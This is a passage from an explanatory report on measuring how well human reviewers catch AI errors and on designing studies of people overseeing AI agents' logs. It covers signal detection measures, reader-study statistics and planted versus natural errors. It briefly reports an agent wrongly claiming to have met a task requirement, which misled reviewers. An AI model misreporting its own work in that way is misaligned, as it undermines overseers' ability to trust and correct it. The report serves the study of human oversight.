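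When the advice differed from their earlier answer, people switched to it 74% of the time if it was correct and 35% of the time if it was wrong. (The published table appears to have the "yes" and "no" columns for switching the wrong way round. As printed, people stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice 5,627 times, although they rejected correct advice only 3,266 times in total.)

The warning made very little difference. People who received it rejected 23.2% of all advice, compared with 22.2% in the other group. They benefited slightly less from correct advice, and there was no clear evidence that wrong advice harmed them less. An organisation using a checklist approach could still count such a warning as a safeguard.

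More specific changes may work better. *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people checked information extracted by an AI. One varied what people learned before the task, and the other how the information appeared during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

### When a hit means something else

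Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report both d′ and c. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The signal was the theme rather than an AI error, so a hit meant finding a theme that was there. Some people had no AI help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI that made no recommendation.

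The three designs that included a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help, meaning that people needed less evidence before they reported a theme. The design without a recommendation had no significant effect on c, and d′ did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can shift people's criterion for the task itself, but it doesn't show how well they catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI were wrong equally often on signal and noise trials, someone who always copied it would have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. Their d′ would be a respectable 1.05 and their c would be 0, yet they would catch none of the AI's errors.

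Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. People with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′, but their criterion, c, was no different. However, this only compares the groups' average criteria. To test whether experts are equally susceptible, researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation moves the criterion in each group.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) treat correct advice as the signal, so a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice. They combined ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They counted only cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's, and found that people followed 34% of the correct advice and about 20% of the wrong advice.

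To treat an AI error as the signal instead, we have to reverse both the signal and the response:

hit rate for AI errors = 1 − rate of following wrong advice = 0.80

false alarm rate = 1 − rate of following correct advice = 0.66

This leaves d′ unchanged at 0.43 and reverses the sign of c, from 0.63 to −0.63, because z(1 − x) = −z(x). So the people Berger and colleagues call conservative advice-takers readily reject the AI's output.

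The table lists the conversions for the studies discussed so far.

| Study | What "hit" or "false positive" means | Conversion when an AI error is the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A "false positive" is a planted score that is too high | It is a type of error, so flagging it is a hit |
| Berger and colleagues | A hit is following correct advice | Reverse both rates as above; d′ stays the same and c changes sign |
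| Benk and Miller | A hit is finding a theme that is present | Impossible without separate results for right and wrong recommendations |
| Peters and Scharlau | d′ measures the sorting of images | Use the rates at which people contradicted wrong and correct advice |
| Wen and colleagues | A "false positive" is approving a wrong answer | It is a miss |

Even after conversion, the rates from Berger and colleagues aren't comparable with the others, because they leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but people disagreed with it in only 13%. In the remaining 10%, they had made the same mistake. If we assume, as Berger and colleagues do, that people who agree with the AI don't change their minds, we can work out the rates for all cases:

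| | Wrong AI judgements rejected | Correct AI judgements rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with advice, disagreements only | 80% | 66% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Person with advice, all cases | 45% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Independent second person, disagreements only | 47% | 29% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

People seem eager to reject the AI's output if we count only the cases where they already disagree with it, but the same people seem reluctant if we count all cases. Both figures are correct, because people tend to stick to their own view when they disagree with the AI but often don't disagree in the first place.

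The last row comes from an alternative that Berger and colleagues propose. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Berger and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: people can't distinguish correct advice from wrong advice well enough, and they take too little of it. The averages suggest that taking too little advice matters more. The second person has almost the same d′ as the person with advice, but has a criterion much better suited to an AI that is usually right. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so the second person chose correctly in about 62% of them, compared with 52% for the person with advice.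 These averages cover very different tasks, so the balance between the two reasons may vary from task to task.

### Reviewing a whole agent task

Some studies of people and agents don't measure how well people judge finished work. *AgentGUI* (2026), for example, tested whether an interface helps people find information. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent logs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Someone could answer every question correctly without noticing that the agent had made a mistake.

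*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working alongside a team of AI agents. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures are much lower than the catch rates above, but they don't measure the same thing, because other agents could catch an error before the person did. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

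*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full detection test. Twelve people each checked eight finished tasks from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web themselves. They said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

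Each participant checked four tasks in the existing interface, which shows the agent's steps and screenshots, and four in a new one. The new interface also listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the existing interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply the following counts:

| | Existing interface | New interface |
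|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| d′, with the log-linear correction | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| c, with the log-linear correction | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. The whole gain in accuracy, and the apparently large rise in d′, comes from two judgements about correct answers. Two judgements are far too little evidence to conclude that the new interface improved people's ability.

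The confidence ratings suggest that the new interface may even have made people's confidence less useful for identifying which answers needed another look. With the existing interface, people who accepted an answer were more confident if it was correct, but with the new one they were about equally confident in correct and wrong answers. An AUC based on the confidence ratings would take this difference into account. However, people missed only 11 errors with each interface, so this difference is uncertain too.

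People who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 seconds with the existing one. The researchers had prepared the new interface's notes by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. This may help explain why people felt more confident in wrong answers.

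An earlier experiment by the same team, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found 39% of the errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. However, each design was tested on different tasks, and the flowchart tasks may have been harder. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. AI reviewers may respond differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that more detailed accounts of the work led some of them to reject more correct answers.

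People who noticed a problem also couldn't always fix it. In the team's first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

The main experiment therefore has clean cases, so we can calculate a false alarm rate from its results. Its accuracy scores don't depend on where people found the error. As with whole-case scoring in radiology, a participant who rejected a wrong answer for a mistaken reason still counted as correct. The researchers used participants' written explanations of their verdicts to study how they had reasoned. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so the experiment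 can't show how much expertise helps.

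## How many reviewers and how many cases does a fair comparison need?

A comparison of expert and novice reviewers usually needs at least ten people in each group and several dozen cases, and more if the groups differ only slightly. Extra cases can't make up for too few reviewers, nor can extra reviewers make up for too few cases, because the scores depend on both which reviewers and which cases happened to be chosen.

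Suppose six experts and six novices read the same 20 flawed reports. The experts catch about 72% of the errors and the novices about 58%. A test that treats the 120 judgements in each group as independent gives p = 0.02. But the judgements aren't independent, since one careless novice accounts for 20 of them. If the individual hit rates in each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test that compares the six experts' rates with the six novices' rates gives p = 0.14. Even that test doesn't account for the role of chance in which reports were chosen, so its result applies only to those 20 reports.

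### How precise is one reviewer's d′?

For a single reviewer who judges n₁ flawed items and n₀ correct ones, the variance of d′ is approximately

**H(1 − H)/(n₁φ(z_H)²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ(z_F)²)**

H and F are the hit rate and false alarm rate, z_H and z_F are their z values, and φ is the height of the normal curve at the given z value. H(1 − H)/n₁ is the variance of a proportion, and dividing it by φ² converts it to the z scale.

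Take a reviewer who catches 7 of 10 errors and flags 4 of 40 correct items. The d′ is 1.8, and its variance is

0.21/(10 × 0.348²) + 0.09/(40 × 0.175²) = 0.17 + 0.07 = 0.25

The standard error is therefore about 0.5, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.8, or from modest to excellent ability. (The standard error of c is always half that of d′, so here it is 0.25.) Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten errors. Ten more errors would cut the standard error to 0.40, whereas 40 more correct items would cut it only to 0.46.

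Ranking individual reviewers therefore takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between two reviewers like this one, a study would need about 155 errors and 620 correct items per reviewer. The formula is an approximation. It fails for rates of 0 or 1 without the usual corrections, and it assumes that one item's outcome doesn't affect another's, which may not hold when one document contains several errors.

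### Why not pool everyone's answers?

Researchers often average the hit rates and false alarm rates in a group and calculate one d′ from the averages. This underestimates ability when people have different criteria. The balanced reviewer from the first section had rates of 0.84 and 0.16, and the eager one had 0.98 and 0.50. Both had a d′ of about 2, but their average rates, 0.91 and 0.33, give a d′ of only 1.8. Averaging the eager reviewer's rates with the cautious one's (0.50 and 0.02) gives a d′ of 1.3. This happens because the ROC curve bends, so the midpoint between two points on it lies below the curve.

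If everyone in a group has the same d′ and their criteria follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the pooled rates give

**pooled d′ = d′/√(1 + s²)**

Pooling can therefore make equally able groups look different. Suppose everyone has a d′ of 2, but the experts learned a common standard while the novices each made up their own, with an s of 1. The experts' pooled d′ would be 2 and the novices' would be 1.4. The fingerprint examiners' d′ of 1.9 comes from average rates, so it's probably a little too low.

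*Docs are ROCs* (2020), a proposal for summarising studies of doctors, recommends fitting separate summary ROC curves for experts and non-experts rather than reducing each group to a single pooled point, which it calls unjustified. It adds that confidence intervals for pooled rates almost always reflect the number of cases but not the number of readers, even though the number of readers matters a great deal when there are fewer than ten.

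### Allowing for both kinds of chance

In what radiologists call a "multi-reader, multi-case" study, several readers judge the same cases. Statisticians often illustrate the analysis with a 1993 study by Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues. Five radiologists used two kinds of MRI scan to look for tears in the wall of the aorta in 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. Their average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other.

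The difficulty is that five readers and two kinds of scan give only ten AUCs to analyse. In 1992, Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz found a way to get more numbers out of the same data. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* works through it on Van Dyke's results:

1. Calculate the AUC, θ, for each reader with each kind of scan.
2. Leave out patient k, recalculate the AUC, and work out a "pseudovalue", Kθ − (K − 1)θ₍ₖ₎, where K is the number of patients and θ₍ₖ₎ is the AUC without patient k. A high pseudovalue means that the patient raised the reader's score.
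3. Do this for every patient, which here gives 2 × 5 × 114 = 1,140 pseudovalues.
4. Use analysis of variance to divide the variation among them into "mean squares" for the kind of scan (T), the reader (R), the case (C) and their combinations.
5. Compare the difference between the scans with the amount of chance variation:

**F = MS_T / (MS_TR + MS_TC − MS_TRC)**

MS_TR is large if the difference between the scans varies from reader to reader, and MS_TC is large if it varies from patient to patient. Both include the leftover noise, MS_TRC, so the formula subtracts it once. For Van Dyke's data, F is 0.547/(0.063 + 0.100 − 0.040), or about 4.5.

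The same mean squares show what happens when an analysis leaves out a source of chance:

| Analysis | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 1,140 pseudovalues as independent | 5.9 | 0.015 |
| Allow for other cases, but not other readers | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| Allow for other readers, but not other cases | 8.7 | 0.04 |
| Allow for both | 4.5 | 0.052 |

The last analysis is the only one that can be generalized to other radiologists and patients, and the only one whose result isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

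Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published an alternative in 1995 that analyses the ten AUCs directly. Their model treats each AUC as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the scan, an effect of the reader, an effect of that reader with that scan, and an error. The errors are correlated, because an easy set of patients raises all the AUCs together. *Chapter 16 DBM method background* uses an analogy from the physicist Robert Wagner to explain why this correlation helps. If someone on shore measures the masts of two neighbouring boats in rough water, the heights vary widely, but the difference between them hardly changes, because the same wave lifts both boats.

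*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (2005) found that the two methods' F statistics have the same form, although the methods look different. Obuchowski and Rockette's approach has a firmer basis, because the other method uses pseudovalues, which aren't obviously independent when they come from the same data. Their approach also works with other scores, such as the wAFROC area.

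But the original version was far too cautious. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* reports that it found no significant differences in 2,000 simulated studies where there was no real difference, when a test at the 5% level should find about 100 by chance. The statistician Stephen Hillis fixed this by changing the degrees of freedom, which determine how large F must be to count as significant. On Van Dyke's data, p is 0.10 with the original degrees of freedom and 0.052 with Hillis's.

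Hillis and Schartz (2018) used the same data in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* to plan a new study with an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. The study would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six, and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. The five-reader study would need just 126 cases if its conclusion applied only to those five readers, or 166 if it applied only to the cases they read.

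Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study that aims to generalise. *Simulation of unequal variance binormal multireader ROC decision data* found in simulations that both methods gave trustworthy p-values with at least five readers and 25 cases of each kind. Studies that small may still miss modest differences.

### When experts and novices are separate groups

In Van Dyke's study, each radiologist used both kinds of scan, so a reader's general skill cancelled out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel out when comparing experts with novices, because the two groups contain different people. Statisticians call this second design "readers nested within test", where the "test" is the level of expertise instead of the kind of scan.

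The analysis starts with a score for each reviewer, such as an AUC, and takes the difference between the group averages. Under Obuchowski and Rockette's model, the variance of that difference is

**S²(1/J_E + 1/J_N) + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)**

J_E and J_N are the numbers of experts and novices, and S² is the variance of individual scores around their group's average. Cov₂ measures how much the scores of two reviewers in the same group would vary together if researchers repeated the study with new sets of cases, and Cov₃ measures the same for an expert and a novice. Researchers can estimate both by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every score.

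More reviewers shrink the first part of the formula, but only more cases shrink the second. If a hard case is equally hard for everyone, Cov₂ and Cov₃ are the same and the second part disappears. But if experts have a particular advantage on some cases, such as look-alike fingerprints, the result depends on how many of those cases happen to be in the test.

Suppose S is 0.06, Cov₂ is 0.0006 and Cov₃ is 0.0003. With ten people per group, the standard error of the difference in AUC is 0.036. Having twenty per group lowers it to 0.031, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.024.

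This design requires more readings than one in which everybody works under both conditions. With the variation seen in Van Dyke's study, Hillis and Schartz calculate that it would take two groups of 10 readers, each reading 135 cases, to match 8 readers who each read 134 cases twice. That comes to 2,700 readings instead of 2,144. The groups can differ in size. In a conference paper, Hillis and Soh (2023) extend the method to 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists who read the same test set.

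The next table uses similar arithmetic to give a rough guide to how many reviewers each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′. It assumes that true ability varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a guess, and that measurement error is the same as for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.8.

| Items per reviewer | True difference of 0.5 | True difference of 1 |
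|---|---|---|
| 10 errors, 40 correct | 27 | 8 |
| 20 errors, 80 correct | 19 | 6 |
| 40 errors, 160 correct | 15 | 5 |
| No limit | 11 | 4 |

These numbers leave out the second part of the formula, so they are too low if everyone reads the same few cases and some of those cases are easier for one group.

### Modelling each judgement

Each AUC summarises one reviewer's ratings of many cases, so an ordinary regression on AUCs can't include both reviewers and cases as sources of random variation. A regression on single yes-or-no judgements can, because each judgement comes from one reviewer looking at one case. A study can therefore use a different method for each measure. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* uses Obuchowski and Rockette's method for the AUC and mixed regression models for yes-or-no decisions.

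The regression that corresponds to d′ and c is a probit model, which predicts the probability of a flag:

**P(flag) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × error + b₂ × expertise + b₃ × error × expertise)**

"Error" is ½ for a flawed case and −½ for a clean one, and "expertise" is ½ for an expert and −½ for a novice. Moving from a clean case to a flawed one then changes the expression in brackets by d′, and its average over the two kinds of case is −c. For the invented experts and novices who caught 75% and 85% of errors, with false alarm rates of 5% and 40%, the coefficients are:

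| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | −0.05 | Average c, with its sign reversed |
| b₁ | 1.80 | Average d′ |
| b₂ | −0.88 | Difference in c, with its sign reversed |
| b₃ | 1.03 | Difference in d′ |

So one analysis gives separate tests of whether experts are more able (b₃) and whether they are more cautious (b₂).

The regression becomes a "mixed" model when it includes terms that vary randomly across reviewers and cases. Each reviewer gets their own criterion and d′, which avoids the bias from pooling. Each case gets one term for how suspicious it looks to everyone and another for how differently it looks to experts and novices. Without these terms, the regression wrongly treats every judgement as independent.

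The case terms also make b₁ and b₃ larger than an ordinary d′, because they account for some of the variation that makes flawed and clean cases hard to tell apart. If the general case term has variance v and the other case term is negligible, dividing both coefficients by √(1 + v) returns them to the usual d′ scale.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, also separate reviewers' proficiency from the difficulty of the cases. The simplest, the Rasch model, sets the log odds of a correct answer equal to the person's proficiency minus the item's difficulty. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2020) applies it to 169 fingerprint examiners from an FBI study. The model allows a fair comparison between examiners who judged different prints because it adjusts for how difficult each examiner's prints were.

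However, the basic Rasch model uses only whether each answer was correct, so it cannot separate ability from caution, and percent correct has the same problem. Modelling whether a reviewer flags each case, with a separate ability and criterion for each reviewer, solves this and gives a model very close to the mixed probit model. Luby and colleagues also used tree-shaped models that treat a judgement as a series of decisions, such as whether a print is usable and then whether it matches. These would suit studies in which reviewers can answer "cannot tell".

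### A useless training course that seems to work

The researchers who tested the 44 fingerprint examiners and their matched novices also simulated a training course that taught nothing. Simulated novices judged 24 pairs of prints before the course and a different set afterwards. The researchers then made some of the non-matching pairs in the second set so easy that everyone was sure they were different.

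Three easy pairs out of 24 were enough to produce a statistically significant apparent improvement more than half the time, and two were enough for the AUC. The novices in the real experiment correctly rejected 48% of non-matching pairs, so including three easy pairs among twelve non-matching ones would raise that to about 61% and their d′ from 0.5 to 0.8.

Recruiting more novices would only make this false result look more certain, because they would all see the same easy pairs. Adding more cases helps, but slowly. With four easy pairs in the second set, the test needed up to 96 pairs in total before the difference was non-significant more than half the time, and up to 192 for the AUC.

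Experts would also find it hard to prevent the problem by picking two equally difficult sets. Luby and colleagues found that examiners overrated the difficulty of moderately difficult comparisons and underrated the difficulty of very easy and very hard ones. A simpler solution is to give half the participants the sets in the opposite order, so that the easier set raises scores before the course as often as after it.

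## How should a study of people checking an AI agent's work be designed?

A study of people checking an AI agent's work should mix flawed logs with clean ones, use both planted and natural errors, and have reviewers rate and locate each problem before they decide what to do with the work. It should measure reviewers' ability to detect errors on a set in which half the logs are flawed, and their caution on a second set in which errors are about as rare as in practice.

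Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy (2013) argue in *Expertise in Fingerprint Identification* that researchers have to trade off fidelity to real work, generality and control against one another. They also warn against concluding from their experiment that fingerprint identification has an error rate of 0.68%. Similarly, a study of agent logs can show whether experts detect errors better than novices, but not what share of errors gets past reviewers at a particular company.

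Some critics think existing studies are too controlled and not realistic enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes experiments on oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they need to assess the agent while it runs. That's a good reason to study live supervision too, but finished logs are better for comparing reviewers, because a live agent may do something different for each reviewer, and then no two people would judge the same case.

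### Which logs to include

About half the logs in the main set should be free of errors, and researchers need to check that they are. A correct final answer isn't enough to show this, because agents often make mistakes along the way and still succeed.

Some of the clean logs should contain correct but surprising content. For example, an agent might report that a school used no electricity in July, and a document in the log might show that the school was closed for rebuilding. A reviewer who reads the document will accept the figure, while one who objects to anything odd will flag it. Without such logs, the second reviewer can appear skilled at detecting errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of ordinary clean logs but 60% of surprising ones, their d′ is 2.5 when all the clean logs are ordinary and 1.3 when half are surprising. Researchers should report false alarm rates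 separately for the two kinds of clean log, because the overall rate depends on the proportion of each they chose.

Tasks with more than one reasonable answer cause problems. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to check an agent's comparison of aquarium tickets, the price varied by day, and three participants each wanted to calculate the cost differently. In the team's next study, the researchers realised only after they had started that "insufficient information" was a valid verdict on some tasks. Before a study, two or three people who know the subject could do each task independently, and the researchers could drop any task on which their answers differ. This would make the test less realistic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people often change their minds about what they want while an agent works, and a test with fixed answers leaves that out.

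### Planted or natural errors?

Researchers who plant an error know what is wrong and where. The crudest way to plant one is to edit a finished log, but then the later steps may not fit the change. A better way, described in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), is to intercept an agent's request to a tool, replace one detail with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and let the agent continue from the result. *Aegis* (2025) starts from runs that succeeded and keeps the agent's settings constant so that the agent behaves the same way each time. If the altered run fails, the researchers know their change caused the failure.

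Even these methods can leave traces that make an error easier to catch. If an agent's plan mentions London but its search covers Manchester, a reviewer can find the error by comparing two lines. That mismatch wouldn't be there if the agent had misunderstood the request from the start.

The best evidence that planted errors are easier to find comes from AI reviewers, and it may not hold for people. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer chips. For the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI, but only 9 of 504 bugs that researchers planted by changing a single element, such as an operator. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%). These pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.4 for the real bugs and 2.9 for the planted ones. This may be because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while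 a real one is in code that a model wrote to look right.

People respond differently to planted and natural errors, although the evidence concerns repair rather than detection. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students who used an AI to write code. When the AI's code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. Students more often edited the code directly after a planted bug, whereas they more often rewrote their request to the AI after a natural failure. Their next attempt was more likely to work after a planted bug. But many natural failures came from unclear requests, and the students could run tests that showed them something was wrong.

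*CORRECT* (2025), however, found that people who looked at failed agent logs couldn't tell planted errors from genuine ones. They judged 47% of the planted errors to be genuine, and only 42% of the genuine ones. (The paper also reports that 53% of the planted errors "received unanimous consensus" as genuine, which is hard to reconcile with the 47%.) But a planted error can look authentic once someone points it out and still be easier to find than a genuine one. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers catch each kind.

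The problem with natural errors is that nobody has a complete list of them. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents reported with the bugs that software maintainers had fixed. Most of the reports that matched nothing on the maintainers' list seem to have been real bugs. Agents also reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while people had fixed more bugs in how programs handle unusual input or in their interfaces to other programs. An answer key of errors that people have already noticed will therefore overstate how well human reviewers detect errors.

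A study should include both planted and natural errors and report them separately. If reviewers catch both at similar rates, researchers can rely more on planted errors in later studies. They also need to screen the planted errors for doubtful cases; Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34.

### How common should errors be?

Equal numbers of flawed and clean logs give the most precise estimate of d′ for a given number of logs. If a reviewer catches 84% of errors and flags 16% of clean logs, the standard error of d′ from 40 logs is 0.48 when half are flawed and 0.79 when a tenth are. With a tenth flawed, the reviewer would need to read about 111 logs to bring the standard error down to 0.48.

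But a balanced set doesn't show how cautious reviewers are at work, because people object less readily when errors are rare. The study should therefore use both a balanced set and a separate set with rare errors. Half the reviewers should start with each, since the first set may affect what people expect in the second.

Researchers can tell reviewers the error rate before each set instead of letting them learn it from feedback. In the fingerprint experiment described earlier, rarity affected people's judgements only when they received feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* analyses blood-cell experiments in which students received no feedback after practice but were told the share of cancerous cells before each block. The students still missed more of the cancerous cells as that share fell. An announced rate is less natural than one learned on the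 job, but it gives experts and novices the same starting information.

Practice cases need the same error rate as the set that follows, because the error rate among cases with feedback can affect how many errors people miss. In a field experiment on a labelling platform, 20% of the images people had to label showed cancerous cells. People also saw other images with feedback, and they missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of those images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

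Feedback during the study can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on six short tasks each. Some of the agent's code had a "silent" defect that passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task. Practice may explain part of the rise, but a study of ordinary vigilance should withhold results until the end.

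The order of cases may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The effect is uncertain because those 11 cases came from only six people, but giving each reviewer a different random order is an easy way to guard against it.

### Instructions, stakes and time

As in Dong and colleagues' study, reviewers should know that the agent makes mistakes but not which logs contain them. If researchers announce an error rate, they can count the planted errors in it and explain the planting afterwards.

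It's harder to make reviewers care. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to reproduce real stakes when people take part mainly for money, and that few studies discuss the possible effects of their payments. Bonuses are often small. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), pay depended on performance but ranged only from £11.40 to £13.80 an hour.

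The required bonus may also depend on the agent's accuracy. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon show that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. A bonus that works in the balanced set might therefore be too small in the set where errors are rare.

The ratio between the penalties matters as well as their size, because it determines the best criterion. Lijo gave an AI reviewer explicit penalties for checks and missed errors, and researchers can do the same for people. But they shouldn't copy the penalty ratio from real work into a balanced set, where half the logs are flawed. If the penalty for a miss there is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should flag about 76% of the clean logs. With equal penalties, their best c is 0. When only one log in ten is flawed, the nine-to-one ratio also gives a best c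 of 0, because the larger penalty for a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors. Using equal penalties in the balanced set and nine-to-one penalties in the rare set therefore makes the results easy to interpret, because a rise in c in the rare set means reviewers have become too reluctant to flag logs, given the penalties.

Giving reviewers plenty of time and outside tools can hide differences between them. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants used the web to do the task themselves instead of checking the agent's log, which the researchers think may have reduced the difference between their two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. A time limit based on how long people spend on such reviews at work would be more realistic than a generous one, though slow, careful readers will do worse under it.

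Researchers also have to decide whether reviewers may use an AI. When Peh and colleagues gave a language model the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. If reviewers can use a model this way, the study measures the person and the AI together. An employer may want that measurement, but it would hide most of the difference between experts and novices.

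### What reviewers record

For each problem they find, reviewers should mark the step, describe what is wrong and rate how sure they are. They should then rate the whole log and choose whether to accept the work, correct it, reject it or pass it to someone else. If they can't judge a log, they should say so in a separate answer and still give a rating.

A study should record what reviewers do about an error separately from whether they notice it, because people can notice an error and still fail to fix it. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran a test or found other evidence that exposed it. In 5 of those, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. In another 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. All nine would look like the same kind of failure in a study that counted only repaired code, though the first five people needed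 help interpreting evidence and the other four needed help with programming.

Detailed questions can change the behaviour they measure. In the labelling experiment, people who gave probabilities missed fewer rare targets than people who only chose between two labels. A study that asks for ratings may therefore find fewer misses than would occur in a workplace where reviewers only click "approve". Researchers who want to predict the miss rate at work should use the workplace's own form. In a comparison of experts with novices, ratings are worth the loss of realism if both groups use the same form.

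### Making the comparison fair

Researchers should define expertise before they recruit anyone, and they need to say what it is expertise in. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their own skill in Python, the programming language of the tasks. The 6 beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. A study that recruited frequent users of agents as its "experts" might have found no effect of expertise. (The skilled groups were small, and self-ratings are a rough guide, so a short entry test would be better.)

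Novices still have to understand the task. If they can't read the log at all, the study will show only that reviewers need basic knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues checked this by first giving everyone a simple programming exercise.

Experts and novices should review the same logs, and researchers should first run a pilot with both groups so they can remove errors that almost everyone or almost nobody catches. The pilot needs more than a handful of people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, a difference that the six-person pilot hadn't revealed. Researchers should choose errors by their average catch rate across both groups. If they keep the errors on which the pilot experts did much better than the pilot novices, they will exaggerate the effect of expertise. Very hard errors may be the ones that do the most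 damage, so researchers can keep a few and report those results separately.

A £20 bonus is a weaker incentive for a well-paid engineer than for a student, so paying both groups the same percentage of their usual hourly rate is fairer. The ratio between the penalties has to be the same for both groups.

### A commercial test as a precedent

The SIAA Standard, a commercial test that Peh and colleagues are developing, already uses several of these ideas. In the part that tests checking, the AI writes a draft and a program inserts errors into it. The designers first asked the AI to state a falsehood itself, but it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. The program adds unsupported claims or removes relevant content, because published studies have found both faults to be common in AI-written summaries. The designers plant errors only in this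 part of the test, because planting them in every task would make every score partly a measure of checking.

True but surprising statements appear alongside the errors. To pass, candidates must meet two separate objectives, catching the errors and leaving correct content alone, so they cannot pass by objecting to everything or accepting everything.

Pass marks like this suit certification better than research. Suppose a task has three errors and three surprising truths, and candidates must judge all six correctly. The balanced reviewer from the first section, who catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of truths, would pass 35% of the time. The eager reviewer, who catches 98% of errors and wrongly flags 50% of truths, would pass 12% of the time, although both have a d′ of about 2. An employer may be right to prefer the balanced reviewer, but a researcher who wants to know whether the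 two differ in ability needs the separate hit and false alarm rates.

The test's designers also check that each task measures the person rather than the AI. Before using a task, they have the AI attempt it alone five times, and they revise it if the AI does as well as a careful person. Five failures are weak evidence that the AI can't do the task, since an AI that succeeds 40% of the time would fail all five attempts about 8% of the time.

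### A specimen protocol

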